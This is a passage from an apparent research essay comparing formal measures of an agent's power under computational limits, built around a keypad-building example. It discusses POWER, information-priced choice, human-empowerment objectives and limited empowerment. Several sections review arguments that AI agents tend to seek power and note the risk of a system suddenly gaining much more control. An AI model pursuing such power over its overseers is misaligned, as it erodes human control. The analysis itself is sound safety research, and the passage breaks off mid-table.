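Here V is the average value of the outcomes when machine M runs program l in the environments E. The definition needs no separate penalty for time, since a slow program acts late and gets worse results.

Russell and Subramanian call behaviour computable if some program eventually produces it, and feasible if some program on a given machine produces it in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian can't yet say which.

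Deadlines and charges for time can favour different programs. In one of their examples, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a six-second deadline, the five-second procedure is best because the slowest one doesn't finish. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the decision's value by 0.05, the net values are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slowest procedure is best.

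Fortnow and Santhanam object that fixed time limits are brittle. With a limit of 100 seconds, an agent that needs 101 gets nothing, although it is hardly less able than one that needs 99. This is a good objection when the limit is arbitrary, but some tasks have real deadlines, such as Russell and Subramanian's example of a mail-sorting machine that jams if it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives.

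### Break-even prices in the keypad building

Suppose that an agent wants the prize in room 7 and gets nothing if it stays in the lobby. Assume for now that the building in version one allows repeated attempts. An agent that tries the million codes in random order needs about 500,000 attempts on average, so a full search is worthwhile only if the charge per attempt is less than about two millionths of the prize's value. The first attempt has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, but the odds improve as the agent rules codes out, so it should either be willing to try every code or not start.

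In version two, the person and the laptop each need about 34,453 divisions on average, which is half the number of six-digit primes. The search is worth doing if a division costs less than about 1/34,453 of the prize. The table uses a rate of $12 an hour for the person's time and $1 an hour for the laptop's.

| Search for room 7 | Average number of steps | Break-even price per step | Average cost |
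|---|---|---|---|
| Version one, repeated entries at ten seconds each | 500,000 entries | 2 millionths of the prize | about $16,700 |
| Version two, person, one division a minute | 34,453 divisions | 1/34,453 of the prize | about $6,900 |
| Version two, laptop, a million divisions a second | 34,453 divisions | 1/34,453 of the prize | about a thousandth of a cent |

The person should therefore ignore a prize of $5,000, while the laptop should search even if the prize is one cent. If the prize instead loses half its value every hour, a person who searches receives about 1/800 of the original value on average, and the laptop receives almost all of it. With a deadline of one hour, the person will almost certainly fail and the laptop will succeed. All three ways of charging distinguish the two agents, which a limit on keystrokes could not do.

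We can also include the charge in POWER, but we have to change the reward. Without discounting, POWER averages the reward over an unlimited future, so a one-off charge would have no effect. The agent must therefore receive a single reward, between 0 and 1, that depends on where it ends up.

Let C be the average charge for finding one code in version two. The agent works out the code of its favourite locked room only if it prefers that room to the lobby by more than C. For C up to 1, its average payoff on the right is then within 1/306 of 17/18 − 16C/17 + C²/2.

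| Average cost of finding a code (C) | Right side, net POWER | Left side, net POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 or more | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The agent has more power on the right side until the charge for a code exceeds about 0.17, or roughly five millionths per division, after which it has more on the left.

### A price per bit

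Counting steps requires knowing which program the agent runs. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, instead set a price on how far thinking changes the agent's behaviour. The agent has a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each choice before it thinks. Thinking turns this into a new policy p, which maximises:

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / p₀(x)]

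The first sum is the expected utility of the choice. The second is the divergence of the new policy from the default, in bits. It is zero if the policies are the same and grows as the agent concentrates on choices it would rarely have made by default. Each bit of divergence subtracts 1/β units of utility.

The logarithm follows from three assumptions. The cost of reaching a result depends only on how probable it was beforehand, less probable results have higher costs, and the costs of successive steps add up. For example, choosing the first three digits of a six-digit code and then the last three must have the same total cost as choosing all six at once. The cost must therefore be a logarithm of the probability, because only a logarithm turns the product of the two steps' probabilities into the sum of their costs.

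Under the best policy, the agent chooses option x with probability proportional to p₀(x) × 2^(βU(x)). It always picks the best option if using information carries no penalty, and keeps to its default, p₀, if the penalty is prohibitive. Researchers also use this formula to model people's noisy choices.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) connects the information penalty to search. Suppose an agent draws options at random from its default distribution until it finds one that is good enough. If a fraction q of draws succeed, it needs 1/q draws on average, and the information penalty is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

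Suppose the agent in the keypad building enters each of the million codes with equal probability by default. Picking one particular code then takes log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits. If the agent is charged about 5% of the prize per bit, the formula gives it a one-half chance of entering the right code. At 2.5% per bit it almost always enters the right code, and at 10% it does so about once in a thousand tries.

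These figures are the same whether the codes are unposted, hidden in a product of primes or chalked on the doors. But in version one, no amount of thinking could give the agent a one-half chance, while with chalked codes it only has to read them. The information price measures how selective the choice is, not how hard it is to work out what to select. Changing the default can correct an individual case, but whoever chooses the default then has to decide in advance what is easy. For example, if the default is to enter whatever is on the door, copying a chalked code has an information price of zero.

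The charge also grows much more slowly than the work. The charge for finding a twelve-digit code is 39.9 bits, twice that for a six-digit code, but a random search takes a million times as many draws. Ortega and Braun left to future work how their charge relates to the time and memory that algorithms need.

They also give an example with a direct charge for each draw. An agent draws balls numbered from 1 to 10 from an urn, putting each one back. Its score is the highest number it has seen, minus 0.02 for each draw. High numbers are rare, and further draws raise the highest number by less and less, so the agent does best to stop after about 35. This charge measures effort only because the agent searches at random and can judge each ball as soon as it sees it.

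### Choosing the exchange rate

Any charge needs an exchange rate between computation and reward. Ordinary POWER doesn't need one, because doubling every reward doubles every score and leaves the rankings unchanged. With a fixed charge, doubling the rewards can change the rankings. If the charge for a code is 0.20 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the left side scores higher, 0.80 to 0.78. If rewards run from 0 to 2 and the charge is still 0.20, the right side scores higher, 1.71 to 1.60.

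Some AI agents have budgets that could supply a rate for charging computation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes systems that decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding what to do. Their budgets may be in dollars, hours, risk or tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). But someone still has to combine these units and compare them with the value of the goal.

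We usually have to infer a person's charge for computation from their behaviour, which makes it too easy to explain whatever they do. Halpern and Pass note that we can make any computable strategy look best by charging enough for all the others. They defend the approach because people do keep using familiar strategies to avoid the effort of switching. Even so, a charge inferred from one choice needs to predict a different one.

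Halpern and Pass consider two players who repeat a game a known number of times, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, and standard theory predicts that both will defect from the start. But suppose both play tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player could gain a little by defecting in the last round, but would have to keep track of the rounds. If using memory lowers a player's utility by more than this gain and the game is long enough, tit for tat is an equilibrium. To test this explanation, Halpern and Pass suggest giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If they then behave differently, the effort of counting may have affected their earlier play.

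Setting the wrong penalty for computation also distorts the keypad scores. If the penalty is too low, the person with the pencil scores 0.94 on the right, as if they could open every room immediately. If it is too high, the laptop scores only 0.50, even though it can find any code in less than a tenth of a second.

Even an accurate price can mislead if we want to know what an agent could do, rather than what it would find worthwhile. Someone who earns $60 an hour gives up more by spending 24 days on divisions than someone who earns $12, so the higher earner has less net power in the building, although both divide at the same speed. An attacker who doesn't care about the expense may search anyway, so a fixed budget is a better way to measure that attacker's power.

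### Who pays for finding the program

A charge for running a program doesn't cover the work of finding it. Halpern and Pass say that they don't charge players for working out which machine is best. They consider this appropriate when players have enough experience to know how the machines behave. Russell and Subramanian likewise give an agent the best program its machine could run and leave the designer to find it.

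Taking the maximum over programs can overstate what the person with the pencil can do, because it assumes they use the faster method even if they have never heard of it. If each of the thousand or so steps in Pollard's rho method takes ten minutes by hand, the work takes about a week, compared with an average of 24 days for trial division.

Charging the agent for choosing the program too leads to an infinite regress, because working out the best choice after that charge is another problem that takes computation and would need its own charge. Ortega and colleagues add that each new problem is typically harder than the one before. In their solution, the agent searches until something interrupts it and then uses what it has found, without reasoning about its own use of computation. Only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off between utility and computation.

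*Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) mentions a simpler way to represent the cost of searching for a better strategy. A player can keep using a familiar program for free but is charged for switching to another. For the person with the pencil, trial division would be free, and the cost of Pollard's method would be the time needed to discover or learn it. If a friend could teach it in a week, learning and using it would take about two weeks, still less than trial division. Without the friend, the person might never discover it. The switching cost has to reflect that difference, or teaching the person the method will appear to add nothing to their power.

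## Averaging what the agent's own method achieves

If the person with the pencil has never heard of Pollard's rho method, a measure that takes the best of all programs still credits them with it. We can avoid this by not taking a maximum at all. Instead, we fix how the agent turns a goal into behaviour and average its success over many goals:

Average success(s) = average over goals g of [how well the agent does by g from s, using its own method]

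When the score averages what the agent's own method achieves, a plan the agent would never find adds nothing to it. The measure also needs no separate penalty for computation, because a method that is too slow fails to reach the goal in the time available.

### Suboptimal POWER

Turner and colleagues define a measure of this kind in an appendix, as a remedy for the lottery problem. They represent the agent by a function called pol. Given a goal, in the form of rewards and a discount rate, pol produces the best policy that the agent knows of. Suboptimal POWER is the average reward per step that the agent collects by following it:

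POWER_pol(s, γ) = average over R and s′ of [(1 − γ) × value of pol(R, γ) from s′]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches after its first action. With no discounting, the formula uses the limit as γ approaches 1. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

Their example adds a starting point to the world with two crossroads. From there, half the actions lead to the easy crossroads and half to the hard one. The easy crossroads has two end states, and the hard one has three, two of which each require a single rare action. The table gives the scores for uniform rewards and no discounting.

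| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER at the easy crossroads | POWER at the hard crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that acts at random gets an average reward. After exploring for a while, it can choose among three end states, and the best of their three rewards averages 3/4. With full knowledge, it can choose among all five, and the best reward averages 5/6.

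The agent in the middle row has less power at the hard crossroads, even though more outcomes are reachable there. It can choose between two outcomes at the easy crossroads but knows how to reach only one at the hard crossroads. It can gain power by going to the easy crossroads, or by learning the rare actions, which would make the hard crossroads the better place to be.

In his talk, TurnTrout added the agent's observation history as an input to the function. This matters in version two of the keypad example. A label and a code chalked on the door both determine which digits to enter, but the person's method is to copy a chalked code at once and, given a label and an hour, to try 60 primes and then guess. The person's suboptimal POWER on the right is therefore 0.50, compared with 0.94 for the laptop, and both score 0.80 on the left.

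The 0.50 is hard to interpret because it comes entirely from the lobby's average reward. An agent with no control over anything gets the same score. By contrast, a measure based on the chance of reaching a goal can give zero for a goal the agent never reaches.

### Counting the goals that a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose such a measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want an AI system that protects and increases people's power without having to know what each person wants, so they measure the power of the people around the AI rather than the AI's.

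A goal is a set of states in which the person counts as having got what they wanted. The person's capability for a goal is 1 in any of those states and 0 in a final state outside the set. Everywhere else it is:

C(s, g) = γ × average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

This is the goal-attainment probability, the chance that the person reaches the goal by their own way of deciding, with a discount for delay. The average depends on how the person behaves when they have that goal, on what the AI does, and on what other people do across all the goals they might have. The person's power, in bits, is:

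Power(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven conditions. Four of them are fairly mild:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goal is which.
- It rises continuously with each capability.
- If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them gives more power.
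- Adding a goal that nobody can reach changes nothing.

A theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu implies that any such measure applies some function f to each capability, adds the results and rescales the total.

The next condition is a preference for reliability. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so an agent with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of achieving two goals must have more power than one with a 0.5 chance of achieving each. This means f must curve upwards.

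Heitzig and Potham also require that a delay that shrinks every capability by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. This leaves only power functions and logarithms as candidates for f. Logarithms and negative powers are undefined at zero, which is the capability for an unreachable goal, so f must be a power function with a positive exponent. Because f curves upwards, that exponent is greater than 1.

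The outer logarithm comes from the last condition, that power adds up across situations that don't affect each other. Suppose someone can have any of four meals and, separately, watch any of eight films. They can attain 32 combinations, and their power should be 2 + 3 = 5 bits. In general, the chance of attaining both parts of a combined goal is the product of the two chances, so the sum over all combinations is the product of the two separate sums, and only a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

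The derivation is weaker for the capabilities themselves, because the conditions on C allow many formulas besides a discounted probability. Heitzig and Potham say that stricter conditions would be hard to defend, and that it is more honest to admit they chose the simplest form that works.

Heitzig and Potham recommend setting the exponent ζ to 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, whatever the exponent. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If one of the k outcomes happens at random whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret this last case as nature having all the power and the person none, so they want its value to be −log₂ k, the negative of the value for full control, which requires ζ = 2. This symmetry makes 2 an elegant choice,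 but it is hardly evidence that people's power works that way.

### How the measure relates to empowerment

For a single choice in a deterministic world, Heitzig and Potham's formula and empowerment both give a fully rational agent log₂ k bits if every outcome counts as a goal. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent has two buttons for two outcomes, and each button produces the wrong outcome one time in ten. With an exponent of 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits.

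They prove that for such single choices, their measure with an exponent of 1 is at least as large as empowerment. With a higher exponent ζ, it is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. They conjecture that something similar holds for longer sequences of choices.

These results assume a fully rational agent. Mistakes by the agent lower the measure but don't change empowerment, which depends only on what the actions would do. The inequality can therefore fail for a bounded agent.

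### Four open doors against sixteen codes

We can apply the formula to the keypad building by counting being in each final place as one goal and using an exponent of 2. Heitzig and Potham require some discounting, so the figures here are limits as γ approaches 1. On the left, the agent can reach four goals with certainty, so its power is 2 bits. On the right, it can always stay in the lobby, and it can enter whichever locked room it wants with probability p, so its power is log₂(1 + 16p²) bits.

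| Agent on the right side | Chance of entering the room it wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Version two, person with one hour | 1 in 1,130 | 0.00 bits |
| Version two, person with 24 days | 0.50 | 2.33 bits |
| Version two, laptop with one second | 1 | 4.09 bits |
| Version one, one attempt | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00 bits |
| Version one, 433,000 attempts | 0.43 | 2.00 bits |

The last row assumes that the building allows repeated attempts and that the agent doesn't have to enter a room it doesn't want. The right side becomes larger than the left when 16p² exceeds 3, at about 433,000 attempts. In version two, the person reaches the same point after about 21 days of division.

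The results depend on the exponent. The right side overtakes the left at 187,500 attempts with an exponent of 1, and at about 572,000 with an exponent of 3. Sixteen unreliable options count for less when the exponent is higher.

This measure gives the person and the laptop different scores without penalizing computation. But it gives nearly the same score to the person with an hour in version two and to anyone with a single attempt in version one, because both almost always fail. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the person, who could learn a faster method, from someone in version one, where no method would help.

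### Noise as a model of human limits

The measure is only as good as its account of how the agent behaves. In the earlier version of this work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham modelled people's behaviour in two steps. The AI first calculates the exact value of each of the person's actions for a given goal. It then assumes that the person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses action a with probability:

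P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / sum over all actions b of e^(βQ(b))

Q(a) is the value of action a. Without discounting, this is the chance that the action leads to the goal. The rationality parameter β determines how noisy the choice is. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always chooses the best action.

This is a reasonable model of someone facing a long menu. Suppose each of k actions attains a different goal. Heitzig and Potham show that the person has the most power when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 items and gives 2.40 bits of power. A menu of 100 items gives 1.51 bits, because the person picks the item they want 17% of the time. Empowerment, by contrast, would keep rising with the length of the menu.

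The same model works badly for the codes. If entering a code is one action with a million possible values, only one of which is right, a person needs e^β = 999,999, or β = 13.8, to enter the right code half the time. With the same β, they would pick a wrong door from the four open ones only about three times in a million. So the model can make the codes moderately difficult only by making everyday choices almost faultless.

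How we divide up the actions also matters. If we treat each of the six digits as a separate choice, the same person with β = 13.8 fails to enter the right code only about 5 times in 100,000 instead of half the time, even though finding the code takes just as much work.

No single value of β fits the person with the pencil. β has to be 6.8 to match their 1 in 1,130 chance after an hour with the label, but 18.4 if the code is chalked on the door and they copy it correctly 99% of the time. Each action has the same value in both cases, since the same code opens the door, but the model takes those values as given and leaves out the calculation the person must do to find them.

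In the 2025 model, β can vary with the state and the goal, so a modeller could set it to 6.8 for labels and 18.4 for chalked codes. These values would give the right scores, but the modeller would have to find out how hard each task is before choosing them, so choice noise would describe the difficulty without explaining or predicting it.

Heitzig and Potham also describe a variant for people who can't see everything. The person has beliefs about the hidden state and updates them by the rules of probability. This accounts for the ignorance in version one but not for the difficulty of factoring in version two, because under those rules factoring takes no effort.

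The 2025 model assumes that people expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not because people think that way. The AI then estimates the person's success separately, using what it will actually do. These choices may be sensible for designing an assistant, but they make the result less suitable as a measurement of the person.

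Choice noise does little harm when the planning is easy. In the paper's one simulation, a human on a small grid was stuck behind a locked door. The human's goal was on the other side, and the robot didn't know what it was. The robot had learned only to increase the human's power, and in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. A person would see the route through such a small grid at a glance, so it hardly matters that the model leaves out the work of finding it.

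### Supplying the behaviour from outside

In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham replace the fixed recipe with a rule, supplied as an input, that gives the probability of each of the person's actions for every state and goal. The rule can come from any source and doesn't have to start from exact values. For the person in version two, it can describe someone who tests 60 primes and then guesses.

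Their own worked examples still use noise, though, and it suits some of them. In one, a person orders a robot to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time at every step. The robot can ask them to confirm the order, and starts again if the answers don't match. With a discount of 1% per step, the person's capability for each goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking a second time lowers the capability slightly, because the extra delay reduces it by more than the extra accuracy raises it. Choice noise describes these errors well because they are slips by someone who knows what they want and how to say it.

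The freedom to use any model means that someone has to provide a good one for a difficult task. The model must give the right chance of success for each goal and budget, and it must represent time spent thinking, for example by including the number of divisions done so far in the state. Otherwise the person at the keypad would behave the same way in the model after a month as after a minute.

If we know the person's method, such as trial division with a list of primes, we can sometimes calculate these chances by counting the steps. For most people and most goals we don't know the method, so we have to estimate the chance of success from evidence. The formula doesn't help with this, since it gives a result whether or not the estimate is right.

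An AI that acts on a wrong figure could do harm. Suppose an assistant has to send the person left or right, and its model assumes the person is as likely to find a code as the laptop is. The assistant would send them right, where their calculated power is 4.09 bits but they would actually spend an hour in the lobby doing long division. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of error, which they call "wishful thinking", and say it is likely to occur in the model of human behaviour.

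### Whether an agent splits into a goal and a method

The discussion after Turner's talk raised two doubts about describing an agent as a function from goals to policies. Ben Pace asked which policies a given agent can find. If we fix the agent's method, we don't have to list them, because we can give the method a goal and see what it does. But we then need a way to get the method. Turner suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human and giving it many different reward functions. He acknowledged that this doesn't explain where the algorithm comes from.

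For an existing agent, this is a practical problem that experiments can help with, but it is harder for an AI that nobody has built. Pace pointed out that some future system might cross a threshold and suddenly become able to take much more control, and said he didn't know how to measure when such things become attainable. Averaging over goals doesn't predict that threshold, because the score rises only after someone has worked out or observed that the system's method succeeds.

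Daniel Filan asked whether agents can be divided up this way. The description fits a learning algorithm well, since it takes a goal and a history and produces behaviour. But a trained program that plays an Atari video game has no obvious place to insert a different goal, even if its neural network represents its current goal somewhere. TurnTrout replied that the split is a useful abstraction even where it isn't literally true, but agreed that Filan's objection would be a concern for anyone who wanted to implement the measure.

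How serious this is depends on the agent. People can adopt a goal that someone else gives them, at least for the length of an experiment, and so can AI agents built on language models, which take their objectives in ordinary language. For the Atari program, it depends on whether we are measuring the trained program or the training algorithm. The trained program can do only one thing, so it has almost no power over other goals. The training algorithm can produce programs for many goals, but then the training time counts toward the budget.

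An agent that has to calculate its own score faces another difficulty. A commenter on the talk suggested penalising an AI's actions according to how well the AI itself would then achieve a wide variety of goals. This creates a paradox of self-reference, because the penalty changes the AI's method, and the method determines the penalty. The commenter proposed resolving this by basing the penalty on how well the AI expects to do. An outside observer who measures a fixed agent doesn't have this problem.

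### Which goals to count

Any average over goals needs weights. One participant in the discussion, habryka, objected that power appears only if you choose a very specific distribution of goals. If most of an agent's possible goals were strange, such as being unable to do anything, the agent would do best by shutting itself off. TurnTrout answered that in a finite world you can draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, which treats all states alike. He conceded that this doesn't extend easily to infinitely many possible utility functions.

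Even in a finite world, the result of treating all states alike depends on how you divide the world into states. Suppose we leave the building unchanged but describe the lobby as ten floor tiles and count standing on each tile as a separate goal. An agent that can't open any locked door then has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits on the right, compared with 2 bits on the left. POWER also rises, from 0.50 to 10/11, or 0.91.

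Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that whoever chooses the set of goals could manipulate the result. They suggest treating every state in the world model as a goal instead. This removes the choice of goals, but the result then depends heavily on how detailed the model is, as in the floor tile example. In 2025 they had rejected a similar idea for that reason, because the scores wouldn't behave well when someone refined the model.

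Another option is to weight goals by how likely the person is to have them. Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the sum over goals with an expected value and letting the AI update the weights as it learns about the person. If it learns quickly, it becomes an ordinary assistant that serves the person's actual goals. If it learns slowly or not at all, it protects their ability to change their mind. These weights also keep the floor tiles from distorting the measure, since few people care which tile they stand on.

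Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises a different doubt about neutral weights. He objects that arguments that AI agents will tend to seek power, including the one by Turner and colleagues, assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. He thinks we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, not what might happen if they used no judgement. He adds that anyone who claims that choosing a good reward function is difficult has to argue for it rather than assume it.

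This is a fair objection to using POWER as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to using POWER as a measure of ability, because we can ask what an agent would achieve with a goal without claiming that the agent is likely to have that goal. For example, a bank may want to know what a burglar could steal from its vault even if most people are honest.

Thorstad also points out that agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A measure based on the agent's own method can include such scruples. If an agent would never threaten the caretaker, the measure doesn't count rooms it could enter only by making threats. That suits predictions of what the agent will achieve, but someone assessing the worst it could do should leave the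 scruples out.

### Options that cannot be ranked without knowing the goals

Some comparisons may have no neutral answer. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility and have unknown goals. Each option gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and each lottery assigns a probability to every final outcome. He assumes that the agent's goals come from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no assignment of utilities, and gives probability zero to indifference between all outcomes.

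Tarsney then considers several ways to define when one option gives more power than another. In the simplest, option A gives more power than option B if A offers every lottery that B does and some others. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose A than B. If A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose A. He admits that real options rarely meet these conditions, since most choices give up some possibilities to gain others.

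A looser definition lets us swap the names of the outcomes before comparing the lotteries. By this definition, the laptop has more power on the right side of the keypad building than on the left, because the seventeen certain outcomes on the right include a renamed copy of the four on the left. But an agent with random goals isn't always more likely to choose the option with more power in this sense. In Tarsney's example, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these lotteries is a renamed copy of the one for going up, and the second is extra. The extra lottery helps only agents that prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would have gone down anyway, so half of all agents still go up.

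Tarsney's main negative result is that no ranking of this kind is complete. In many situations, we can't fully rank an agent's options by power, or by anything else that is useful for most goals, unless we know something about the agent's goals. He expects such rankings to be more informative about agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

The person with an hour in version two shows how this can happen. We have to apply Tarsney's definitions to the lotteries the person's own method produces, although he wrote them for agents without computational limits. On the left, the person can have any of four outcomes for certain. On the right, they can have the lobby for certain or a 1 in 1,130 chance of any locked room they choose. Neither set contains a renamed copy of the other, because the right offers only one certain outcome and the left offers no chance of reaching more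 than four outcomes.

Even when people's goals are drawn from a distribution that treats all the places alike, the side most of them would choose depends on how strong their preferences are. If the value of each place is independent and uniform, about 80% choose the left, since the best of four rooms usually beats the lobby. If instead each person cares about just one of the 21 places and hardly at all about the rest, 17 out of 21 choose the right, because even a tiny chance of the place they want is better than none.

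Heitzig and Potham's measure still gives a definite answer, 2 bits on the left and practically none on the right. It adds up how well the person does on each goal rather than counting the goals that favour each side, so a 1 in 1,130 chance adds almost nothing. This seems the better way to measure what the person can achieve, but the ranking depends on the formula as well as the building. With unposted codes and between 187,500 and 433,000 attempts, the right side ranks higher if the exponent is 1 and the left side if it is 2.

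## Limiting or estimating the channel from actions to outcomes

We can also account for an agent's limits by keeping the formula for empowerment but changing the channel it describes. Under that formula, the agent can choose any actions as its signal. Some researchers instead let the agent keep only a few action sequences. Others record what the agent does and estimate how much information passes from its actions to outcomes.

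### A small repertoire of action sequences

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2009) limit how many action sequences an agent can remember in *Impoverished Empowerment*. An agent that remembers only four sequences has at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment in any environment. They thought it implausible that evolution or learning could take account of every possible sequence.

The agent first examines every short sequence, usually of no more than about six actions, and then commits a few to long-term memory. The selection has three stages:

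1. Calculate ordinary empowerment, which gives the outcomes of each sequence and how often to choose it.
2. Sort the sequences into as many groups as the agent can remember, so that the group reveals as much as possible about the outcome.
3. Keep one sequence from each group.

In their experiments, the agent moved north, south, east or west on a grid with walls. In one layout, the 64 possible sequences of three moves led to only 16 cells, because going north and then west, for example, ends in the same place as going west and then north. An agent with room for 16 sequences kept one for each cell and lost no empowerment. With room for 12, it dropped the four cells that the most sequences led to. When it could keep only four of the 4,096 sequences of six moves, it kept ones whose final cells no other sequence reached.

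Anthony and colleagues call the surviving sequences "meaningful" because they tend to follow the main directions or go through doors and across bridges. They judged this by looking at maps of the results and didn't compare the sequences with routes people would choose.

A small repertoire also lets the agent look much further ahead. In one test, it selected 16 sequences of five moves, extended each by five more moves in every possible way, and selected 16 of the results. It then extended and selected once more. It searched 33,792 sequences instead of the roughly one billion possible 15-move sequences, and the ones it kept still included routes in all four main directions. But an early selection may discard the beginning of the best long plan.

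### Sokoban and Pac-Man without goals

Ordinary empowerment counts the states an agent can reach, so a dead end counts as much as an open room. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, address this by working out where all the continuations of m further actions would lead after each sequence of n actions, and averaging the results. Their method then groups sequences whose futures overlap, treats each group as one strategy, and keeps the sequence in each group with the most empowerment to come. They call this soft-horizon empowerment, because the agent plans n steps exactly and the next m only approximately.

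They tested it on box-pushing puzzles based on Sokoban, with no goal. In the first puzzle, a box blocked the doorway between two rooms. The agent could keep two of the 256 sequences of four moves, with a second horizon of three moves. Over 1,000 runs, about 95% of the results were split almost evenly between pushing the box to one side of the doorway and pushing it into the doorway. With a second horizon of five moves, 93% of the results had the agent standing next to the untouched box, where it could still push the box either way. That position gave it 5.25 bits, compared with 4.95 for clearing the doorway at once.

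The second puzzle had three boxes in separate traps. Of the 268 million sequences of 14 moves, only 13 recovered a box as fully as the time allowed. The agent kept four sequences. Over 100 runs, it recovered the three boxes 81%, 43% and 69% of the time, and all three together in 35% of runs. The search was easier because the 268 million sequences led to only 229 different states, and the program knew the rules, so it could discard all but one sequence for each state.

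In a maze game based on Pac-Man, three ghosts chased a player that had no score to maximise but could predict their moves fairly well. Anthony and colleagues ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of horizons. Without a second horizon, planning further ahead didn't help the player survive, because a state in which it was dead counted as one more state it could reach. Adding a second horizon of even one step helped, and survival then generally improved as either horizon grew.

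Another test compared soft-horizon empowerment with an algorithm that counted available moves. An agent stood on a wall between two rooms, and there was an even chance that the controls in the eastern room were scrambled, so that "north" might mean "south". With normal controls, the soft-horizon agent had chosen the two rooms about equally often. Now it chose the western room in all 1,000 runs, because its empowerment was lower in the eastern room, where it couldn't predict what its controls would do. The move-counting algorithm hardly changed its behaviour, because scrambled controls allow just as many moves.

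### Four sequences in the keypad building

With a limit of four sequences, both sides of the keypad building score 2 bits, in both versions and for every agent. On the left, the agent keeps one sequence for each open door. On the right, the selection would normally keep four correct codes and drop the lobby first, because nearly a million entries lead to the lobby and only one leads to each room. Raising the limit to 17 restores the full 4.09 bits.

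The codes remain because the first stage calculates ordinary empowerment from a complete model of the building, including the working codes. The limit applies to what the agent remembers afterwards, but not to the search. The preference for outcomes that only one sequence reaches makes this worse, because an agent is least likely to discover those outcomes by trial and error.

Context-free empowerment, which averages over the codes that might be right, would correct version one, but version two is harder to correct. Suppose the agent's model can test an entry by dividing it into each of the sixteen labels. The first stage would still find every code by testing a million entries, which takes 16 million divisions. The laptop and the person with the pencil would get the same score, although the divisions would take the laptop 16 seconds and the person about 30 years.

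### The information that gets through

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment, which counts only what gets through under the agent's actual policy. They wanted an AI assistant to help a person without having to work out what the person wants. In each state, they take the mutual information between the person's action and a future state, drawn at random with nearer times more likely. Averaging over the states the agent visits gives:

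Effective empowerment(π) = average over states s of I(A; S⁺ | s), with actions chosen by π

Here π is the agent's policy and S⁺ is the future state. The formula takes no maximum, so a plan the agent never finds contributes nothing. This quantity is also easier to estimate than ordinary empowerment, because an observer needs only recordings of what the agent does.

Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. In all three kitchens they tried, it earned more reward than an assistant acting at random. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for the random assistant and 5 for an earlier method based on empowerment. They used a program trained to imitate people as the human player and didn't test the method with real people.

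In the keypad building, suppose the agent wants each place on its side equally often. If it wants a locked room, it tries to work out the code from that room's label in the time available, and guesses if it fails.

| Agent | Left side | Right side, keeping four sequences | Right side, effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one, one attempt | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.00 bits |
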